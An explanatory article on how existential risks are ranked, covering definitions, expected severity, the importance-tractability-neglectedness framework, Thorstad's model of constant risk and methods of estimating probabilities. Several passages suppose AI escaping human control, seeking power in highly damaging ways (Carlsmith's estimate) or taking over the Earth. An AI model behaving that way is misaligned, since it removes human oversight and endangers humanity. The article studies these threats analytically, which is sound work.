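# How existential risks are ranked, and how beliefs about solvability change the order

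## What a ranking of existential risks measures

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, a large asteroid impact, and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Some philosophers, charities and forecasters have published ranked lists of these risks, which donors and researchers can use to decide what to work on. A risk may rank first because it is the most likely, because it has the greatest expected harm (its likelihood multiplied by its severity), or because extra work on it would do the most good. These measures can produce quite different orders.

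### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition covers lost potential, it includes disasters that people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives several examples. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world forever, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

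A thought experiment shows why it is awkward to count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a world regime that prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage came when the regime took hold. The concern is also only with premature extinction, since, as Greaves notes, humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe.

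A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who apply the term loosely to risks that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". There is no agreed threshold for the number of deaths, and each study sets its own.

In 2022, the United States Congress enacted a narrower definition of "existential risk", now part of the U.S. Code, that covers only the potential for human extinction. It defined "global catastrophic risk" to cover events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back at the global scale. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential catastrophe in American law, although it is one in Bostrom's sense.

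Permanence is also a problem, because nobody living under such a dictatorship could be sure that it would last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition based on lost value ties the subject to the values of a particular group. They argue that Bostrom's account classes a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, just as it does extinction through nuclear war. They would separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are good.

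Greaves grants that the badness of extinction is controversial. It depends, among other things, on whether the absence of future happy people is a loss and on how much weight suffering has against happiness. So people who compile a ranking make a moral choice before they estimate any probability. For example, whether technological stagnation is a candidate for the list depends on how they define existential risk.

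### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom describes the magnitude of any risk using three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member. Probability is the best current subjective estimate of how likely the outcome is. Combining scope and intensity gives six types of risk, which he illustrates as follows.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
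|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable outcome or find ways to live with it. A terminal outcome kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, as a life sentence in prison does to the prisoner. Bostrom classifies a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as global and endurable, though he adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

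Probability in this scheme depends on what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but the people deciding did not know that, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time. Ranking risks by probability therefore means ranking estimates, and a discovery in physics or biology can change the order even if the dangers themselves do not change.

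Bostrom also writes that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if human action can greatly raise or lower it. A risk can meet one condition without the other. He concludes, for example, that people today can safely leave the risk of a hostile alien civilisation destroying humanity to later generations, because they can do nothing about it now. That reason would apply however likely such an attack was.

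### Likelihood, expected severity and marginal value

Readers often take a single list as the answer to three separate questions. The first is which catastrophe is most likely. The second is which has the greatest expected severity, meaning its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. The third is where giving one more unit of money or time would do the most good. Economists call the good done by that extra unit its marginal value.

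An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a world of 8 billion people faces risks A, B and C over the same period, and only deaths among those people count as harm. The last two columns show what an extra $1 billion would achieve against each risk.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
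| A | 20% | 80 million | 16 million | 1% | 160,000 |
| B | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| C | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 50% | 4 million |

Risk A is the most likely, twenty times as likely as B. Risk B has the greatest expected severity, with five times the expected deaths of A and ten times those of C. Risk C ranks last on both measures, but a donor should fund work on it first because the next billion dollars would avert 25 times as many expected deaths there as it would against A. Averting one expected death costs $250 for C, $6,250 for A and $12,500 for B, so B is the worst use of the money even though it has the greatest expected severity.

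The order also depends on how existential risk is defined. Risk A would kill one person in a hundred, and if the other ninety-nine could rebuild, it is a global catastrophic risk, not an existential one. Without it, B ranks first in both likelihood and expected severity. The two rankings agree whenever all the risks on a list would be about equally bad. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, uses this point. If the chance of extinction is one in six from artificial intelligence and one in 100,000 from an asteroid, then eliminating the AI risk is worth about 17,000 times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk.

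That ratio doesn't show how much of either danger a given sum would remove. The essay mainly objects that Ord estimates probabilities at length but hardly tries to estimate how far extra effort would reduce each risk. He relies instead on the rule that the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total when the risks respond equally well to effort, or when nobody knows which responds better. The objection has some force, since the essay gives examples of risks that look very different in this respect even before close study. Scientists understand the biology of pandemics fairly well, for instance, whereas researchers disagree about how a disaster with AI would unfold.

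Published lists of risks measure different things. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists scenarios roughly in order of probability. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the most "pressing" problems as those where an extra year of work has the greatest impact, which is a measure of marginal value. Other lists cover different subjects and time horizons. According to a catalogue of risk reports from the World Academy of Art and Science, the consultancy Eurasia Group puts "US political revolution" first among its top risks for 2026, and the Global Challenges Foundation's report on global catastrophic risks begins with climate change.

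Two people can therefore agree on most of the facts and still disagree about the order. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* favours work on engineered pandemics over work on climate change, partly because pandemics could be more destructive and partly because climate change receives over ten times as much investment. A reader might object that climate change is the more certain of the two, but that is a point about likelihood, and 80,000 Hours could accept it without changing the rank of either problem.

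### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody can look up how much the next billion dollars would reduce an existential risk, so a common approach is to split that quantity into factors that are easier to estimate one at a time. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the method to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and defines the factors so that their product is the good done per extra dollar or worker.

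Importance, or scale, is how much good would come from solving the problem entirely. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in the effort spent on it. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives, expressed as one over the total. Written as ratios, they give

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar.

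The percentage of the problem solved appears once below the line and once above it, and so does the percentage increase in effort. Both cancel, and the marginal value of a dollar remains. Cotton-Barratt (2016) presents the same identity in the notation of calculus. If V is value, S the share of the problem solved and R the resources already in use, then

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R).

He calls the step mathematically trivial but defends it because each factor on the right is easier to interpret and measure than the quantity on the left. The identity holds whatever the facts are, so any evidence that a particular risk deserves priority has to come from the estimates of the factors.

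Applying the factors to the invented risks shows where C's advantage comes from. Suppose the world already spends $100 billion on A, $10 billion on B and $1 billion on C.

| Risk | Importance: expected deaths averted per 1% of the risk removed | Tractability: % of the risk removed per 1% more spending | Neglectedness: % increase in spending from $1 billion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160,000 | 1 | 1 | 160,000 |
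| B | 800,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 80,000 |
| C | 80,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 4 million |

Risk C is half as important as A and, in the technical sense, half as tractable. It still ranks first because so few people work on it that a billion dollars doubles the effort. Most people would call C the easiest of the three to solve, since that billion dollars removes half of it. This everyday sense of "easy" means progress per dollar, whereas tractability in the technical sense means progress per percentage increase in effort. Someone who switches between the two will count neglectedness twice. How tractability changes as effort grows is harder to estimate, and the estimates depend on models with their own assumptions.

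The boundaries of a problem also affect its score. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. Someone with a motive could therefore raise or lower a problem's score by redrawing its boundaries. The same boundaries must also apply to every factor. An analyst who divides the importance of all pandemics by the money spent on engineered ones alone will get an inflated, meaningless score.

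A problem can have a high marginal value without being the one that should receive the most money overall. Cotton-Barratt compares two gold fields, a small one where the gold is easy to reach and a large one where it is harder to dig. The first miner should go to the small field and the next ten to the large one. He calls the value of a little extra work marginal priority, and the total that the world should devote to a problem absolute priority. He thinks marginal priority suits individuals and small groups, while absolute priority is often the right notion for society as a whole.

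The invented risks behave in the same way. If each additional $1 billion spent on C halves the remaining risk, the first five billions avert 4 million, 2 million, 1 million, 500,000 and 250,000 expected deaths. A sixth would avert 125,000, fewer than the 160,000 it would avert if spent on A. After $5 billion, C therefore ranks below A on the marginal list, even though beliefs about the two risks haven't changed.

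Optimism about a risk can lower or raise its rank, depending on what someone is optimistic about. If they expect the catastrophe to be avoided without further work, they will assign it a lower probability, which makes that work less important. If they expect further work to succeed, they will rate the risk as more tractable, which moves it up the list.

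## Expected severity, or how probability and loss are combined

Most of the disagreement about expected severity concerns how bad a catastrophe would be, because nobody can judge that for human extinction without deciding how much the future is worth. Many writers on existential risk think the future is worth so much that preventing extinction outranks almost every other goal. Their argument has four premises:

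- Losses are comparable. A famine, a war and the end of humanity all have a place on one scale of badness.
- Future people count. It is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
- Extinction forfeits the whole future. No later generation can make up for it.
- Probability scales the loss. A 1% chance of a catastrophe is one hundredth as bad as the certainty of it.

Cremer and Kemp cite a low-range estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still be born even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. If the loss from every existential catastrophe is roughly the same, AI ranks first on Ord's estimates for the next century, at 10%, ahead of engineered pandemics at 3% and nuclear war and climate change at about 0.1% each.

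In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead breaks the ethical part of the argument into four questions. He answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that additional periods of flourishing do not have diminishing value, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. A different answer to any of the four questions can undo this conclusion. At a discount rate of 1% a year, for example, about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now count as much as one life today.

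In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who says he is a wizard offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the promise is so large that the expected value still favours handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp object that expected-value arguments about existential risk have the same structure. According to them, researchers usually reply that dangers such as advanced AI are likely enough to deserve action anyway. That reply may justify the top of a ranking, but it leaves open how to treat very improbable risks further down.

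### Parfit's comparison

The best-known test of these premises is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* draws the general lesson that nearly all of the severity of some global catastrophes comes from their effects on the long-term future.

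In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. For someone who counts only people alive today, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. If the second war also prevents 10¹⁶ future lives and those lives count equally, the second step is more than a million times as bad as the first.

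Philosophers disagree about which of these is right. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future people from existing. Public opinion does not settle the matter either. *The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes experiments in which small changes to the question made more people focus on the long-term consequences. The researchers concluded that laypeople's views on how bad extinction is may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it.

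### Recovery after a collapse

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the first war rebuilding civilisation. If they never do, that war destroys nearly as much of the future's value as extinction would. The expected long-term loss from a collapse is therefore the probability that humanity never recovers, multiplied by the value of the future.

Humanity might fail to recover from a catastrophe because the survivors die out or because they never regain an advanced civilisation. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report the researcher's view that catastrophes tend to spare some regions and that as few as 300 survivors could restore the population. A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave more than 75 million. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation*,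 concludes that survivors could regain industry, but that it could take much longer than the first time because they would have less access to resources and would have to relearn crucial skills.

This evidence is thin. The 2022 study is now labelled "outdated research", and 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* warns that its conclusions could be wrong because there has been so little work on the subject. Humanity may also have to recover more than once. If it has a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse and goes through seven of them, the chance that it recovers every time is 48%.

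Recovery matters most for the rank of nuclear war. Bostrom classes an all-out nuclear war as an existential risk because humanity might not survive it or rebuild, but he excludes a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, fifty times his figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. These figures imply that humanity would fail to recover from about one full-scale war in fifty. That share would have to be 60% for nuclear war to match the 3% for engineered pandemics. Nuclear war would still rank below AI, at 10%, even if humanity could never recover from a full-scale war.

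The philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if humans died out, another species could evolve intelligence in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, or aliens could settle this part of the universe. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) thinks it more likely than not that nonhuman life would develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. This weakens the premise that extinction forfeits the whole future, but more for some risks than for others. A pandemic that killed every human could leave other species intact, whereas an AI that took over the Earth and spread through space might displace any successor. If the chance of an equally valuable successor were 60% after a pandemic and zero after an AI takeover, the expected severity of AI would be more than eight times that of engineered pandemics, instead of just over three times.

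### Risks in combination

Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so the value of removing one depends on the size of the others. Ord illustrates this in *The Precipice* with two independent risks, one of 10% and one of 90%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total to 90%, a cut of one percentage point, while removing the 90% risk lowers it to 10%, a cut of 81 points. Removing the larger risk is therefore 81 times as valuable, although that risk is only nine times as probable.

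The reason is that removing one risk helps only if the other does not destroy humanity anyway. If the risks are p and q, removing p raises the chance of survival by p(1 − q), and removing q raises it by q(1 − p). The ratio between the two gains is

q(1 − p) ÷ p(1 − q) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)].

This is the ratio of the odds of the two catastrophes, which are 9 to 1 for the larger and 1 to 9 for the smaller, so it equals 81. The result changes again if the risks are not independent. If the smaller catastrophe would happen only in cases where the larger one happened too, the total risk would be 90%, and removing the smaller risk would achieve nothing.

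In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to imagine running an organisation that had $100 million to divide among three independent risks. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending would reduce that likelihood. Across the experiments, which had 2,072 participants in total, people responded to how much the money would achieve but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one of the paper's examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

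The effect is much smaller for risks of the size that appear on published lists. In the first experiment, the chance of surviving a disaster could be anything from 1% to 99%. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed with a commenter that the difference is modest when humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving each risk. With AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3%, removing the AI risk is worth 3.6 times as much as removing the pandemic risk, while the ratio of the raw probabilities is 3.3. The order of the four risks stays the same.

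### Risk factors

Risks can also interact when one event makes several catastrophes more likely. Ord calls such an event or condition an existential risk factor. His main example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could lead governments to build new weapons or stop cooperating on common dangers. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* points to the Second World War, which left the United States and the Soviet Union as rival superpowers. The Cold War that followed sped up rocket development and led the two countries to stockpile thousands of nuclear weapons.

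The size of a risk factor is the difference between total existential risk and what that risk would be without the factor. Suppose the total is 15% if the great powers stay at peace and 20% if they fight, and the chance that they fight is one in four. The total risk is then 16.25%, and the prospect of war accounts for 1.25 percentage points. Ord gives a similar estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, where he says that great-power war adds more than a percentage point of existential risk this century, which is more than all natural risks combined. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* counts only existential catastrophes due directly to war and puts the risk between 0.05% and 2%.

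On Ord's figures, preventing great-power war would reduce existential risk at least ten times as much as eliminating the direct risk from nuclear war or climate change. Great-power war does not appear on a list of catastrophes because the entries for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons already include its harm, and a separate entry would count that harm twice. It makes more sense to keep two lists, one of the ways humanity's future could be lost and one of the conditions that make those outcomes more likely.

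### Thorstad's model of constant risk

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that making the world safer is often no more valuable when the world is more dangerous, though it seems obvious that it would be. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same probability, r, of an existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction.

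The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

The future is worth only four centuries of human life if existential risk is 20% a century, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or v ÷ r. The value of the action is the product of the two:

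(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but survival is worth only five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance of survival by one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one century. By contrast, removing one percentage point of risk does more good in a safer world, because the future it protects is longer.

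Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If each century is more valuable than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but pessimism lowers its value even more sharply. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 50,000 times the present century when the risk is 0.2% a century, and only 4.5 times when it is 20%. Supposing that one action can reduce risk in every future century doesn't help the pessimist much either. At 20% a century, cutting all future risks by a tenth is worth five ninths of the present century's value.

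This result does not change the order of purely existential risks, because a percentage point of extinction risk has the same value whether it comes from AI or an asteroid. It matters when a list also includes disasters from which humanity would recover. Suppose a nuclear war destroys all the value of two centuries, after which civilisation continues as before. The war destroys 0.2% of the future's expected value if existential risk is 0.1% a century, and 36% if it is 20%. At the higher risk, a 5% chance of such a war would raise nuclear war from a thirtieth of the expected severity of engineered pandemics to more than half, counting only pandemics from which humanity would not recover. People who are pessimistic about survival therefore have reason to rank recoverable catastrophes higher.

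### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply is that risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" when it gains the power to destroy itself, and is much safer if it survives. If so, a small reduction in risk today could secure an extremely long future.

Thorstad works out what this reply requires. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. If S is the expected value of the future once the safe period begins, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

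f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first term cannot exceed v. The second can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The following table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the dangerous period carries a 20% risk per century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
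|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares the short period to a weekend on which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day, with a long and happy life to follow. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the danger instead lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

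Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk would be extremely valuable if the dangerous period were short, but he thinks the arguments that it will be short are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so far and so fast. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, and a small Mars colony would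 offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

Some critics think he demands too much. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expects people to keep spending on safety until reducing risk further costs more than it is worth. With a vast future at stake, they might not stop until the risk is very low. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

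Beckstead's point matters because the reply holds even if the danger is not certain to pass. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will end after two centuries, with risk then falling to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will never end. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16v, or 160 times what the constant-risk model gives. To keep Thorstad's conclusion, one has to be quite confident that no such period of safety is coming, and the weakness of the arguments for one is not enough to justify that confidence.

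Thorstad also leaves out Bostrom's suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad says the question is too large for his paper. If Bostrom is right, making AI safe would remove the largest risk on Ord's list and also protect against the rest, which would put AI further ahead in the ranking.

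### Moral assumptions in the measure

Thorstad accepts the ethics of the standard argument for the sake of discussion, but Cremer and Kemp dispute them. They argue that the dominant approach to existential risk combines three uncommon beliefs. Transhumanism values the chance for people to become enhanced or digital beings, or be replaced by them. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so creating more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that people should, in some situations, choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

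Cremer and Kemp object that an expected-severity figure hides beliefs about which futures are valuable. Ord tries to avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's "potential" and leaving it to later generations to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what it is. They grant that most people would want to avoid extinction, but expect much less agreement about which other futures are worth protecting.

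One reply is that people with very different values can agree on preventing these catastrophes. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists five reasons Ord gives for caring about existential risk, based on the future, the present, the past, humanity's virtues as a civilisation and its place in the cosmos. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why people should worry about extinction, but do not show that the far future outweighs everything else.

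Shulman and Thornley's reply is stronger because it leaves future people out of the calculation. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. Since such an event would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter.

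Shulman and Thornley's argument supports working on the same dangers but changes their order. The figure for nuclear war rises from 0.1% to 5%, which puts it ahead of engineered pandemics at 3%. But the pandemic figure, they note, leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without ending civilisation. If those add more than two percentage points, pandemics return to second place. AI stays first either way, although they call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

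Cremer and Kemp also dispute AI's place above climate change. Scientists have a lot of data about the climate, so they can examine each way warming might kill everyone and find most of them unlikely. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that does not exist. Cremer and Kemp think this lets the more speculative danger rise to the top just because nobody can rule it out. Bostrom treats such uncertainty as a reason to put a danger on the list, but that doesn't determine how high the danger should rank.

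Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly while the survivors were already struggling. Climate change could then rank much higher than its direct risk of 0.1% suggests. To overtake engineered pandemics, it would have to account for about three percentage points of existential risk, or nearly a fifth of Ord's total of one in six. Cremer and Kemp do not estimate its contribution, so their argument is a reason to doubt climate change's low rank but does not establish the correct one.

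## Where the probability estimates come from

Estimating expected severity requires a probability. The most severe catastrophes have never happened, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, so researchers can't get their probability by counting past cases. They rely instead on smaller past events, models of how a catastrophe might unfold, or people's judgement.

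*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and informally rates ten methods of estimating likelihood. The table gives the ratings for eight of these methods. Accessibility means how easily a small research group can use the method, and utility means how much the results help with policy.

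| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
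| Structured expert groups | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The three methods with the best overall scores are Bayesian networks, adapted scientific models and structured expert groups. They are also among the hardest to use, which helps explain why so many published figures come from weaker methods.

### Past events and near misses

Historical frequency works best for recurring natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Researchers count how often the event has happened and assume the rate will continue. For events larger than any on record, they fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it.

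Even for natural pandemics, which have a long record, the historical rate is only a starting point. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes how participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Most teams put the historical rate at about 0.3% a year, which implies a chance of 20% or more by 2100. Most participants then lowered the figure because medicine has improved. The median estimate was 8.1% among experts on biological risk and 3.6% among generalists with a strong forecasting record.

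The historical record is even less informative about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that some participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Most used a rate of zero, because neither bombing came close to killing 10% of humanity. Some then applied the "rule of three", which states with 95% confidence that an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly probability below 3/n. For 77 years, that upper limit is 3.9% a year. At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely, so the absence of one so far rules out few estimates of the risk.

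The record is also biased, because people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived. Researchers call the missing disasters an "anthropic shadow". Counting near misses is one way to get more information. Beard and colleagues give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.4% a year. There is about a two in three chance that a century of records would contain no strike, but it might well contain asteroids that passed close by. It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss, however. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) ask whether an aeroplane would have to miss a building by one metre or by two to qualify.

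Such choices can greatly change the result. Beard and colleagues report that two analyses of the risk that influenza research might start a pandemic used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### Causal models

A causal model breaks an unprecedented event into steps that are easier to judge. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the conditions that could produce it. If several conditions must all hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on those before it.

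The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the same kind of multiplication to AI. He gave a 65% chance that it would be feasible by 2070 to build AI systems capable of strategic planning, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones at 40%, and the chance that some deployed system would then seek power in highly damaging ways at 65%. These multiply to about 14%, and further steps lowered his estimate to 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

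Breaking the problem into steps like this shows critics which step to dispute and policymakers which one to block. The result still depends on the quality of its inputs. Rowe and Beard cite a model of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia whose 90% confidence interval ran from 0.001% to 7% a year, a 7,000-fold range.

A Bayesian network is a more flexible version, in which the probability of each event depends on the state of the others. It is better suited to conditions that influence one another, but Beard and colleagues found no one who had applied it directly to existential risk. Researchers on climate, pandemics and asteroids can also adapt existing scientific models. These models have the best ratings in the review, although most were not built to study extreme outcomes.

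### Individual judgement and Ord's estimates

Of the sources Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument, including every source on AI. Opinions are quick to produce, and the media like a number from a famous scientist. But people tend to be overconfident, especially when their name is attached to the figure, and few of those who published estimates had taken training that can improve estimates in a few hours. Some figures were never meant as best guesses. Rowe and Beard say the engineer Martin Hellman deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take his estimate seriously.

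The best-known estimates of existential risk are Ord's, which cover the next hundred years. He puts the risk at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. Ord, who revisited some of these figures in 2024, says that they only indicate the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%, so pandemics could rank above AI. Nuclear war and climate change would still rank below both, at no more than 0.3% each.

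Ord's figures also allow for people responding to the dangers as they grow. Beard and colleagues assume that most estimates describe a world where people keep working on each risk about as hard as they do now. Ord's figure for one risk and another author's figure for a second risk may therefore be based on different assumptions about future effort.

The main criticism of these estimates is that readers cannot trace them back to the evidence. Beard and colleagues criticize other authors for discussing a hazard in detail and then stating a probability without a method that connects the two. The same criticism applies to Ord. The blog post *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* argues that estimates of 1% to 3.3% for existential catastrophe from biological causes are too high, and says their defenders have not clearly described the threat. The lack of a traceable method doesn't show that Ord's figures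 are wrong, but it makes them hard to correct, because readers cannot tell which step in the argument a new finding about virology should change.

### Structured groups

Averaging many people's opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only if the people judge independently. Researchers often survey experts at conferences, as they did in Oxford in 2008, and people who attend the same conference may share friends and biases. Structured methods are designed to make group members examine one another's reasons. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they can revise their answers.

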